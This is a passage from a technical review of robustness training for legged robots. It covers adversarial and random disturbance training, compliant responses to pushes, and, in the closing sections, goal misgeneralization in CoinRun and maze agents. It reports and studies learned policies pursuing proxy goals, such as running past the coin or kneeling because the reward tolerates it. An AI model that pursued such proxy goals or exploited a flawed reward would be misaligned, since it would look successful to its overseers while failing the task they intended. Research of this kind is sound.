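The alternating method still worked on Pinto and colleagues' test problems, which were a pole on a cart, a swimmer and three simple legged figures that move in a vertical plane. They trained 50 policies per task against the adversary and compared them with policies trained without any disturbance. Even in tests without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies collected more reward on average on every task except the pole, which was easy for both groups.

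### How strong should the adversary be?

Pinto and colleagues control the difficulty through the adversary's maximum force. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. As the limit rises, the robot practises on worse outcomes, until the adversary can stop it from doing the task at all, leaving it nothing to learn from. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still set the limit by hand, at a force meant to give enough practice without lowering performance. Even a good limit may stop working during training, because the adversary can learn faster than the robot and overwhelm it, as Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Taming the Adversary*.

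Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested random forces on a simulated quadruped in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*. They write that these forces usually go up to 30 N. When they used forces of up to 100 N from the start, training collapsed. Raising the limit gradually from 0 to 100 N prevented the collapse, but the final policy was worse than one trained with their adversary. They suspect that late in training the random forces were no longer difficult enough, in direction as well as in size.

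An adversary can also make a robot overcautious. When Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid policy against an adversary that interfered at every step, it did worse in undisturbed simulation than a policy trained with random disturbances.

One possible way to discourage the adversary from setting impossible tasks is to reward it for regret, the gap between the robot's reward and the most that any policy could get, because that gap is zero when the task is impossible. The methods below instead penalize the adversary for using force, restrict when it can interfere, or combine it with random disturbances.

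### Putting a price on force

Control engineers have long measured robustness by how much a system amplifies disturbances. The H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio of the error's size to that of the disturbance that caused it. If the norm is low, even the worst disturbance causes little error for its size.

Long and colleagues adapted this ratio to walking. At each step, the cost is the highest possible task reward minus the task reward the robot actually gets, where the task is to follow the commanded velocity and keep the body level and at the right height. They then require

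total cost / total force < η

The adversary maximizes cost − η × force, so it pays η for every newton. The method of Lee and Lee, called CoDRA, has no separate price. Its adversary directly maximizes

total cost / total squared force

while the controller tries to reduce the cost. Three invented attacks, each a single push, show what difference these choices make:

| Attack | Force | Cost it causes | Cost / force | Cost / force² |
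|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-timed nudge | 20 N | 10 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Harder push at the same moment | 40 N | 30 | 0.75 | 0.019 |
| Very hard push at a poor moment | 100 N | 40 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

An adversary that maximizes cost alone chooses the 100 N push. With a force penalty of η = 0.5, the 20, 40 and 100 N pushes score 0, 10 and −10, so Long and colleagues' adversary would choose 40 N. CoDRA's adversary would choose 20 N, because going from 20 N to 40 N quadruples the squared force but only triples the cost. Both methods therefore steer the adversary towards pushes that exploit weaknesses rather than pushes that are simply strong.

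Long and colleagues update the limit η after each round, setting it to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the ratio just measured, so it becomes stricter as the robot improves. If the robot exceeds the limit, the robot's training gives the limit more weight. The robot may exceed it briefly when a step leads to a state with lower expected cost.

They also prove a bound on the robot's long-run average cost if a related condition holds in every state the robot keeps visiting. The proof takes the adversary as given, so it covers only the forces that adversary applies. Training also enforces the condition only on average. The bound is therefore better understood as a way to stabilize training than as a safety guarantee. Lee and Lee state that CoDRA gives no formal guarantee.

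### Results with a price on force

Long and colleagues compared four policies for the Unitree Aliengo, a quadruped. Two were trained against a learned adversary and two against random forces whose maximum grew during training. One policy in each pair was trained with the limit on the cost ratio and the other without it. All forces stayed below 100 N. The team then measured how well each simulated robot followed its commanded velocity on slopes, stairs and uneven blocks, with 32 repetitions per test.

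Under continuous random forces of up to 100 N, the full method matched standard random training on slopes and did better on the other terrains. The policy trained against an adversary without the ratio limit failed immediately on every terrain, doing worse than the policy trained with random forces and no adversary.

The full method also followed commands more accurately under half-second pushes of 150 N from random directions, which were 50% stronger than any in training. The team then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The other three policies failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many. This is the most demanding of the tests because each new adversary could adapt to its target's weaknesses. However, the team compared only one trained policy of each kind.

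In a separate simulation, a quadruped learned to walk on its hind legs while an adversary applied forces of up to 50 N. Under forces of 100 to 150 N, it fell less often than one trained with random forces. On hardware, the Aliengo withstood kicks and pulls on its trunk and legs, and a Unitree A1 kept standing on its hind legs when heavy objects struck it. Long and colleagues don't report success counts for these demonstrations or compare them with another policy.

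Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on much simpler machines but with better statistics, training each method 20 times. In the harder task, a cart has to balance a double pendulum, a pole with a second pole hinged on top. During training, the adversary pushed the upper pole sideways with a force of up to 5 units. In the test, a constant sideways force replaced the adversary. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better.

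| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (Pinto and colleagues' method) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (Pinto and colleagues' method) |

CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force level, including 6, which lies outside the training range. But its advantage at 6 is only marginally significant, and it was not robust there, falling in 78% of episodes compared with 8% at a force of 4.

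Training with random forces worked much better than training without disturbances but never matched CoDRA, which shows that the learned adversary contributed something beyond continual disturbance. However, this may not have been the strongest possible comparison. Lee and Lee drew the random forces from a bell curve centred on zero. If they drew a new force at every step, pushes to the left and right would largely have cancelled out, whereas the force in the test always pushed the same way. A random force that stayed constant for a whole episode would have been better training for that test.

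CoDRA had no clear advantage with a single pendulum. At the largest force, its average cost was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for Pinto and colleagues' method and 28.8 for training without disturbance, but these differences were not statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated adversary does the most damage. A single pendulum recovers easily, but in their double-pendulum task a fall ends the episode with a penalty.

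### An adversary with its own goal

Zhang and colleagues do not simply give the adversary the negative of the robot's reward. They argue that such an adversary may stop improving, after which the robot becomes good only at resisting weak attacks. Theirs earns reward when the humanoid falls, tilts, rotates or moves vertically, and its training favours attacks that also lower the robot's own expected reward. At each step it sets a switch b to 1 to interfere or to 0 to wait, and it pays a fee λ for interfering:

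adversary's reward = instability − λ × b

Like the adversary's strength, the penalty for interfering (λ) can be set too low or too high. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 made the adversary interfere less often and improved the performance of the robot trained against it. Raising it further, to 10, made interference too rare for the robot to learn much from it, and performance fell.

After adversarial training, the humanoid succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% against the adversary that had defeated the earlier policies every time. The 95.7% is weaker evidence of broader robustness if the humanoid had already practised against that adversary than if the adversary was new, as it was in Long and colleagues' test.

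The humanoid also followed its commands more accurately, but the size of this gain is uncertain. The published version of the study reports that the average velocity error under random disturbances fell from 0.28 to 0.21 m/s. An earlier version reports a fall from 0.212 to 0.204 m/s.

That earlier version also describes trials on a real Unitree G1, in which Zhang and colleagues tested two policies 20 times on each of five terrains:

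| Real terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Adversarial training raised the total from 64 to 90 successes out of 100. If the two policies were equally good, gaps as large as those on slopes and stairs would each arise by chance only 2 or 3% of the time. The gaps on the other three terrains are too small to be convincing individually, but all favor adversarial training. In another test, which required imitating 48 seconds of dancing, the randomly trained policy lost its balance after 26 seconds and the adversarially trained one finished.

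Another way to keep the adversary realistic is to use part of the robot's own body. In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) train opposing policies for a humanoid's upper and lower body, so the legs learn to walk while the upper body disturbs them.

### Combining adversarial and random disturbances

A random disturbance generator can be seen as an adversary with no purpose. At the other end of the scale is an adversary that always chooses the most harmful action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* uses this scale to make the game between policy and adversary easier to solve. It notes that training at the random end is an ordinary maximization problem but gives a less robust policy. Shi, Zhang and colleagues instead combined random disturbances with adversarial ones when they repaired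 their policy, and most of the disturbances they used were random.

In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) added an adversary to training that already included random disturbances. Their two-legged robot, TopA, weighs 20 kg and has linkages that couple each knee to the ankle. Training varied friction and mass and included random pushes of up to 2.5 m/s. After 1,000 rounds, the team froze the walking policy and trained an adversary for 200 rounds, then froze the adversary and trained the walking policy for 200. They repeated this cycle five times. The adversary could alter the velocity commands and the robot's reading of gravity's direction, and could apply forces to the feet.

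The largest difference appeared when the team added random noise to the commands of a simulated robot walking forwards. At the highest noise level, the robot succeeded in 12 of 100 runs without adversarial training and in 73 with it. At the next level down, the figures were 34 and 85.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the cycles give the walking policy 1,000 additional rounds of practice, and it is unclear from the study whether the policy without an adversary received the same. That policy also fell in a separate test of walking forwards without added noise, so it may have been a weak baseline.

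Both policies completed a 100-metre indoor course on the real robot. The policy trained without the adversary took about 6 minutes, and TopA, which was trained with it, took 3.1 minutes. Adversarial training evidently didn't make TopA too conservative to walk at a useful speed, although completion time also depends on how the operator steers.

### Disturbances the adversary could not produce

TopA's adversary could alter the robot's commands, so the gain under command noise is only weak evidence of broader robustness. The table lists the tests that come closest to measuring broader robustness.

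| Study | What the adversary controlled | Test beyond its reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | forces on the body or feet | changed mass and friction | more reward than training without disturbances |
| Long and colleagues | forces on the trunk | none in the comparisons | not tested |
| Lee and Lee | sideways force on a pole | changed masses, double pendulum | lowest cost in 8 of 9 combinations |
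| Zhang and colleagues | sensor readings, motor commands, joint gains and torques | real gravel, sand and grass | 55 of 60 successes, against 44 with random disturbances |
| Maslennikov and colleagues | commands, gravity reading, forces on the feet | steady force on the torso | upright for 9.7 of 10 seconds on average, against 8.5 without an adversary |

Robustness spread in each study that tested it, but some of the test conditions resemble the adversary's pushes more than they seem to. Pinto and colleagues designed their method around the idea that an error in the simulated physics acts like an extra force. An additional kilogram, for instance, pulls the body down with 9.8 N and resists every acceleration, and an adversary can imitate both effects by pushing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* also reports that the adversary of a one-legged hopping figure learned to counteract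 gravity and reduce friction while the figure touched the ground. The figure had therefore practised something close to hopping on a slippery floor before the friction test.

TopA's torso test is similar. The adversary pushed only the feet, but both policies had already trained with random pushes on the body. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid often had to cross thin ridges between terrains. Its map of the ground missed these ridges, and the randomly trained policy tripped on them. Their adversary could not add ridges, but it could distort the map, so the policy trained against it had practised walking with an inaccurate map.

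This explanation also suggests that practice against pushes may not prepare a robot for a false tilt reading, because a false reading is not a force. None of the three studies whose adversaries only push the robot reports a test with false sensor readings.

Training with random disturbances is also a stricter baseline for robustness than training with none, and Pinto and colleagues compared their method only with the weaker baseline. Lee and Lee did include random forces, but averaged over all nine mass combinations, CoDRA's cost of 0.89 was not statistically distinguishable from the 1.28 for random forces. With a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost rose to 6.17, while a method whose adversary sometimes replaced the controller's commands had a cost of 1.65.

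Zhang and colleagues' terrain trials on a humanoid are the best evidence that training against an adversary can give broader robustness than training with random disturbances of the same kinds and sizes. For quadrupeds, Long and colleagues compared the two kinds of training only under forces on the trunk. They varied the ground friction while training all four policies, but did not test whether the policy trained against the adversary coped better with friction outside that range.

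## Does a robot that stays upright still do what it was told?

Most push tests count falls, so they measure only survival, meaning whether the robot is still upright at the end. A robot can survive and still do badly at command tracking, which is how closely it follows its commanded velocity. It can also survive by walking in a way nobody wanted. Xie and colleagues noted that a Laikago robot could pass their balance test at the wrong speed.

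The commanded velocity is sometimes the wrong standard, because a person who pulls on a robot may be trying to lead it somewhere.

### A robot that walked on its knees

The clearest example of survival without the intended task comes from *Beyond Domain Randomization*, by Dai, Yang and colleagues. Their robot, TRON 1, has two legs and weighs about 19 kg. It stands on two points instead of flat feet, which makes it very sensitive to changes in mass and friction. The team tested it with 15 kg on its torso, about 80% of its own weight, and on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. They compared five policies:

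- **Narrow range:** trained with loads from −1 to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2, so both test conditions lie outside the training range.
- **Wide range:** trained with loads from −1 to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5, which covers both.
- **Wide range with memory:** the RMA method of Kumar and colleagues, which infers hidden conditions from recent movement.
- **Fitted simulator:** trained with the load and friction that best reproduced recordings from the test condition.
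- **Adapted:** the team's own method, which retrains the narrow-range policy inside a learned model of the physics.

All five were trained in one simulator and tested in another. The test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new velocity command every 10 seconds. The success rate is the share of these 100 segments without a failure. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Success, 15 kg load | Velocity error, 15 kg load (m/s) | Success, slippery floor | Velocity error, slippery floor (m/s) |
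|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3% | 1.29 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Wide range | 0% | not reported | 0% | not reported |
| Wide range with memory | 70% | 0.44 | 95% | 0.28 |
| Fitted simulator | 96% | 0.32 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Adapted | 97% | 0.24 | 99% | 0.27 |

The two scores of 0% on the slippery floor have different causes. The fitted simulator used a friction of 0.89 instead of 0.25, so its policy trained for a floor with far more grip. The wide-range policy stayed stable, but in a deep crouch. Under the load it walked on its knees. Dai and colleagues explain this as a way to lower its centre of mass and cope with its whole training range. They required upright walking, so they scored the gait as a failure and left out its other results.

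A test that counted only falls might have ranked this policy near the top. Without the velocity errors, we also cannot tell how much of the task the robot was failing to do. It may have followed its commands well while walking on its knees, in which case only its gait was wrong.

### Did the robot's goal change?

The published reward suggests a simpler explanation for the robot's behavior than that it gave up walking properly to avoid falling. The right-hand column of the table below gives the estimated effect of kneeling on the reward at each step, assuming both knees touch the ground and the body is 30 cm too low.

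| Reward term | Weight | Effect of kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded horizontal velocity (0 to 1) | +1.5 | none if the robot keeps up |
| Match to commanded turning rate (0 to 1) | +0.75 | none if the robot keeps up |
| At least one foot on the ground | +1 | −1 if only the knees touch |
| Each other body part in contact | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Body height, squared distance from 0.65 m | −1 | −0.09 |
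| Tilt of the body, squared | −5 | none if the body stays level |
| Feet pressing or moving at the wrong time | −0.5 per foot | 0 to −1 |

Body height has little effect on this reward. Walking 30 cm too low reduces it by 0.09 per step, while a velocity error of 0.25 m/s reduces it by 0.33. Leaving aside the small penalties for effort and jerky motion, a perfect upright gait receives 3.25. Kneeling lowers that by about 0.6 if the feet keep touching the ground in the right rhythm, and by about 2.1 if they leave the ground and swing about. Either way, a kneeling robot that follows its commands still receives some reward at every step, whereas a fallen robot receives no more if a fall ends the episode.

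Kneeling can therefore have the highest average score, like the crouched gait on slippery warehouse floors. Suppose upright walking scores 3.25 in simulated worlds where it works and zero where it fails. The higher-scoring version of kneeling then has a better average than upright walking if upright walking fails in more than 18% of worlds. If training draws loads evenly from −1 to 20 kg, 24% of them exceed 15 kg, so an upright gait that collapsed above that weight would average less than this version of kneeling. The lower-scoring version would have a better average only if upright walking failed in more than 64% of worlds.

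The policy with memory supports this explanation. Other policies walked upright under 15 kg, so it is possible, but a policy that cannot tell a heavy load from a light one has to use a single gait for both. Memory lets the robot adjust its gait to the load, and the policy that had it reached success rates of 70% and 95% with the same wide range. If the robot had learned a different goal, it would not be obvious why adding memory restored the original one.

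Training may also have got stuck on kneeling. Robots with heavy loads fall constantly at first, and if kneeling is the first thing that works, small changes back towards standing may only cause more falls. All three training runs scored 0%, so the result wasn't due to a single unlucky run, but all three could have got stuck in the same way. Researchers could test this by training an upright policy further on the wide range to see whether it starts kneeling, or by comparing the average rewards of the two gaits. Dai and colleagues report neither test.

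The kneeling gait is not a good example of goal misgeneralization, which requires a distribution shift. Both test conditions were inside the wide training range, and kneeling probably already earned a good reward there. The mismatch is between the reward, which gives height very little weight, and the test, which gives a score of zero to any gait that is not upright. Dai and colleagues conclude only that wide randomization can make a policy conservative and that this gait did not meet their requirement. They do not say how much reward the kneeling policy earned, so the explanation in terms of average reward is an inference from their reward weights.

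### Retraining inside a learned model

Dai and colleagues avoid the wide range by adapting the policy to one condition at a time:

1. They train the policy in simulation on the narrow range. At the same time, a second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the robot's next state from the last 16 states and actions.
2. They run 20 different policies under the new condition and record about 30 minutes of movement.
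3. They train the dynamics model further on these recordings.
4. They continue training the policy with PPO, using the dynamics model in place of the simulator. This step needs no more time on the robot.

The 20 policies come from a pool of 320 versions saved during the original training. Their variety matters because recordings of one good policy contain little except good walking. A dynamics model trained on such recordings predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the simulator. With the amount of data held fixed, the retrained policy's normalized reward rose from 0.15 when one policy produced the data to 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320.

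The policy could also learn to exploit errors in the dynamics model. To prevent this, the model makes several predictions at once, and the policy loses reward where they disagree. Each imagined run also lasts only two seconds, so errors cannot build up. In simulated tests on the slippery floor, the full method succeeded in 94% of runs. Success fell to 78% without the penalty for disagreement, and to 13% with imagined runs of 20 seconds.

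The reward depends on quantities that the real robot cannot sense, such as the velocity of its body. A separate part of the model learns to predict these in simulation and stays fixed afterwards. Under the load, adaptation reduced the error in predicted forward velocity from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s.

In the simulated comparison, the adapted policy's velocity error under the load was 45% lower than the memory policy's and 25% lower than that of the policy from the fitted simulator. On the slippery floor, however, the adapted policy was barely better than the memory policy, which needed no recordings from the test condition. The gap in success rate under the load is uncertain because the memory policy's success rate varied greatly between its three training runs.

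The team tested the narrow-range and adapted policies on the real robot, running each five times with a load and five times on an oiled plastic sheet. The narrow-range policy failed all ten trials, while the adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the sheet. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 99%. The team did not report hardware trials of the other three policies, so the kneeling gait is known only from simulation.

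The method suits a robot that will carry the same load for weeks, but it cannot prepare a robot for a sudden change because each new condition requires another half hour of recordings.

### What counts as a fall?

Different laboratories would score the kneeling gait differently. Tan and colleagues ended an episode when Minitaur tilted by more than 29 degrees, so a robot that kneels with a level body would pass. *FACET* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) counts any ground contact by a body part other than the feet as a failure, so the same robot would fail at its first step.

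*iGPC* (2026), a study of humanoids, also counts knee contact as a fall if the force exceeds 10 N for three control steps in a row. In its push test, a simulated humanoid can grab a rail to steady itself. After the hardest pushes, which changed its velocity by 2.5 to 3 m/s, it fell in 17% of trials, compared with 40% for a policy that could use only its legs. However, a robot that never lets go of the rail gets the same score as one that walks on.

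### When the push is an instruction

A person may push or pull a robot to stop it or lead it somewhere, but the usual reward discourages the robot from cooperating. When the commanded velocity is zero, a robot that lets someone lead it at 0.5 m/s receives only 37% of the maximum standard velocity reward, while one that plants its feet and resists receives the full amount.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training with random forces often biases policies towards resisting them, because the reward explicitly favours stability under those forces. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about humanoids that learn to copy recorded human movements. If the robot earns reward for the same movement regardless of the force on it, it learns to be as stiff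 as possible.

Margolis and colleagues trained a standard policy under exactly the same forces as their compliant one. In simulation, the standard policy made the robot's hands behave like springs with a stiffness of about 550 newtons per metre, so a 20 N pull would move a hand by less than 4 cm. Softer joint springs would not necessarily make the robot more compliant, because the policy can move the joint targets to compensate. They conclude that a robot's stiffness depends above all on its reward and training data.

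It is less clear whether the pushes themselves make a policy stiffer. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that the peak force needed to move the wrist of a standing Unitree G1 humanoid was 25 N for a policy trained without outside forces and 51 N for one trained with forces of up to 30 N on its hands. But the order reversed in a simulated hugging test, where the hand force settled above 20 N for the policy trained without forces and exceeded 13 N for the other. Both policies were stiffer than intended, so the reward seems to affect stiffness more reliably than the pushes do.

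A robot should sometimes resist outside forces, and Lyu and colleagues, like PACE, estimate those forces so that it can. But the same estimate could help a robot either resist a gust or follow a person's hand.

### Rewards for giving way

Xu and colleagues changed what the robot has to track. Their simulated Unitree Go2, a quadruped, learns to move like an imaginary mass attached by a spring and damper to a target:

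mass × acceleration = Kp × (target position − position) − Kd × velocity + outside force

Here Kp and Kd describe this imaginary spring and damper, not those in the joints. To make the robot walk at a commanded velocity, the controller keeps the target a fixed distance ahead of it, equal to Kd/Kp times that velocity. The spring then pulls with a force of Kd × commanded velocity. Once the robot moves steadily, the acceleration is zero and the equation becomes

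velocity = commanded velocity + outside force / Kd

A push therefore changes the robot's target velocity. With Kd = 4, a steady pull of 2 N adds 0.5 m/s, which the standard reward would penalize as an error. With a larger Kd, the robot resists more. The operator can set both values while the robot is running.

The reward compares the robot's position and velocity with those of the imaginary mass. Real legs cannot reproduce the mass's motion exactly, so the calculation restarts from where the robot was 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 seconds earlier and averages the three results.

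Leng and colleagues use a similar rule for the Booster T1, an adult-sized humanoid, but give separate rewards for matching the commanded velocity and for matching a velocity proportional to the outside force. The weights of the two rewards always add up to 2. They vary the weights at random during training and give them to the policy as an input, so an operator can change the balance later. With a forward command and a sideways pull, the robot can combine the two and walk diagonally.

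Lu and colleagues attach imaginary springs to a humanoid robot's shoulders, elbows and hands and cap the force of each at a limit between 5 and 15 N. If a person pulls harder than the limit, the imaginary arm gives way, and the robot earns its reward by doing the same. The robot also incurs a penalty when the contact force exceeds the limit by more than 10 N.

Margolis and colleagues found that it was not enough to add a reward for yielding. Standard training ends an episode when the robot strays too far from the recorded movement, so a robot that yields is cut off as if it had failed. They instead compute in advance how the whole body should move when a force displaces one hand by

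displacement = force / stiffness

and reward the robot for matching that movement. At their lowest stiffness of 40 newtons per metre, a 20 N pull should move the hand by 50 cm, and at the highest, 1,000, by 2 cm. The accuracy of the robot's estimates sets these limits. Its force estimate is off by about 4 N on average, and at 40 newtons per metre this already misplaces the hand by 10 cm, the largest error they accept.

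A robot can be made to give way without retraining its policy. Cai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ILA*, left three existing humanoid policies unchanged and added a separate network. This network infers from recent movement how someone is guiding the robot's arms, and alters the arm movement the policy has to copy. The robots could evidently already balance with their arms in the guided position. They had resisted because they were still copying the original movement.

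### How much force does it take to lead a robot?

The measurements on real humanoids all point the same way:

| Source | What the person did | Standard policy | Compliant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | moved the wrist of a standing G1 | 25 or 51 N | about 10 N, the chosen limit |
| Leng and colleagues | led the T1 by its neck, shoulder or hand | over 25 N, often beyond the gauge's 30 N limit | about 10 N |
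| Cai and colleagues | pulled a G1's wrist out to the side | target never reached; peaks of 70–77 N | target always reached, with 11–19 N |

The last comparison is the most systematic, with ten trials for each of the three policies, both with and without the added network. The study also tested *GentleHumanoid*, which reached the target in all ten trials with an average force of 12 N.

For quadrupeds, there are demonstrations but fewer measurements. With the stiffness (Kp) set to zero, Xu and colleagues' real Go2 followed a string tied to its body, and a fingertip could start or stop it. When the simulated robot walked into a wall at 1.5 m/s, the impulse was up to 80% smaller than with a velocity-tracking policy trained on the same pushes. With a high stiffness, the compliant policy also let the real robot pull a 10 kg weight over a pulley, whereas the velocity-tracking policy failed beyond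 5 kg.

Compliance can make a robot less accurate, though, even when nothing is touching it. In simulation, the compliant humanoid that Margolis and colleagues trained had an average joint error of 5.0 degrees while picking up a box, compared with 2.0 for the standard policy, and 11.1 degrees while dancing, compared with 5.2. They call this a minor increase, but the error more than doubled in both tasks. In walking, the difference was only 0.3 degrees.

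### Surviving by going along with the push

Giving way to a push can also prevent a fall, which makes survival an even poorer measure of command tracking. Xu and colleagues pushed their simulated quadruped sideways with a peak force of 400 N, twice the maximum used in training. The velocity-tracking policies resisted stiffly or fell, while the compliant policy stayed up by temporarily leaving its commanded course and moving sideways with the push until it regained its balance.

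Leng and colleagues pushed their simulated humanoid for one second in every five. They recorded falls and joint torques, but not how closely the robot followed its commands. Each figure in the table is the share of 20 trials that the robot survived.

| Policy | 30 N | 40 N | 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Adjustable, full weight on commands | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Adjustable, equal weights | 100% | 85% | 50% |
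| Adjustable, no weight on commands | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The setting with no weight on commands has the highest survival rate, or ties for it, at every force. Its lead over the other adjustable settings is too small to be reliable with 20 trials, but an engineer choosing by this table would still pick the setting that puts the least weight on following commands. All three adjustable settings did better than the standard policy at 40 and 50 N, so training the robot to give way seems to help even when it is set to follow commands.

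Simulated tests by Cai and colleagues show that policies with the same fall rate can differ in how well they follow a guiding force. In 243 trials per method, a force guided one hand towards a target. A standard policy and *GentleHumanoid* both fell in 2.9% of trials, but the hand ended up 17.8 cm from the target with the standard policy and 2.6 cm away with *GentleHumanoid*. However, *GentleHumanoid*'s other arm strayed from its intended movement by 10.6 degrees, compared with 2.7 for the standard policy. This would matter if that arm were holding something.

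The right measure thus depends on how the robot is supposed to respond to a force. *CoDance* (2026) trains a humanoid to follow a human partner without any velocity command, so its motion can't be compared with one. *BRACE* (2026) lets an operator switch a humanoid between exerting a chosen force and maintaining its movement against a load. Which response someone wants doesn't depend on the force alone, since a guiding hand and a snagged cable can pull equally hard. In most of these designs, a person therefore chooses the stiffness, force limit or weights. Margolis and colleagues call choosing the stiffness for each task a key problem for future work.

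## Do varied and adversarial training keep a learned goal stable?

The most direct tests of this use mazes and simple video games, not robots. They compare the same two training methods: drawing the training conditions at random, and letting an adversary choose them. Here each condition is a level, or one layout of a maze or game, so the adversary picks layouts instead of pushes. The trained policies can usually navigate levels they weren't trained on, and researchers record where they go.

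### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right was a proxy goal that had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

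A program generated new obstacles for each training level, so the levels varied widely. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires some variety of this kind. A policy trained on too few layouts tends to memorize a sequence of moves, and in a new level it fails at everything. Varied obstacles made the CoinRun policy competent, but they gave it no information about whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

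The success rate can hide this failure, much as a count of falls can hide a robot's poor command tracking. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the policy collected a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. They think the small difference may come from the policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible to their own policy, and the policy's reward hardly changed.

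Identifying the exact proxy the policy had learned is harder. Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so its goal was to keep moving right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, however, predicted the most future reward just before the wall. The policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

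When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the policy went for the coin much more often in the test, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the policy to find it anywhere. The policy needed more variation in a maze, where it learned to reach cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the policy kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

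### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

A policy that misses the coin might be pursuing something else, or it might simply be lost. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the policy's path is under two explanations:

p_agent(path) = sum over goals g of P(path | g) × P(g)

p_device(path) = sum over aimless policies d of P(path | d) × P(d)

The first explanation is that the system moves towards some goal, and the second is that it follows fixed rules of movement that serve no goal. If the first makes the path more probable than the second does, and the reward is still low, the case is goal misgeneralization under this definition.

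Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. One path led to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that this path was goal-directed, the same as for a path that reached the true goal. The probability was only 7% for a path from a policy that had memorized its route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of every goal the policy might have, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

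Shah and colleagues add the condition that the policy must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally treat a policy as having a capability if a little further training brings it out quickly compared with learning it from scratch. Without this condition, a policy that could no longer do the intended task but did something simpler well would count as having the wrong goal.

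One of their examples came from an existing system that nobody had designed to fail. A policy had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order without being told the order. During training, a partner often visited them in the correct order, and the policy learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then supplied a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The policy followed this partner just as skilfully, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than random movement. The reward had been correct throughout training, and the policy received its past rewards as an input.

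A policy can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another game used by Shah and colleagues, apples add a point, monsters subtract one, and shields destroy monsters on contact but add nothing. They trained one policy on 25-step games, where monsters are almost always present and shields are therefore useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A policy trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

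Longer games and moved coins both make training more varied. Shah and colleagues warn that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety, and that many features of the world never change during training.

### How a proxy goal survives random training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when random variation is enough and when an adversary does better. Its running example is a mouse in a maze, where the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.

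Their definitions compare the two goals level by level:

- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are of this kind.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward there by more than C.

A maze with the cheese outside the corner usually distinguishes the goals, unless the only route to the corner runs through the cheese. Training on a level that doesn't distinguish them can never make a policy give up the proxy, because a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward there.

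Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1. The total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. As in domain randomization, the training objective is J_train(π), the average total reward of policy π over randomly drawn training levels. J_use(π) is the same average over the levels met in use, and a star marks the highest value any policy could reach. Because training is never perfect, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds a policy whose training average is within ε of the best.

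Their first theorem concerns this average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and satisfies both

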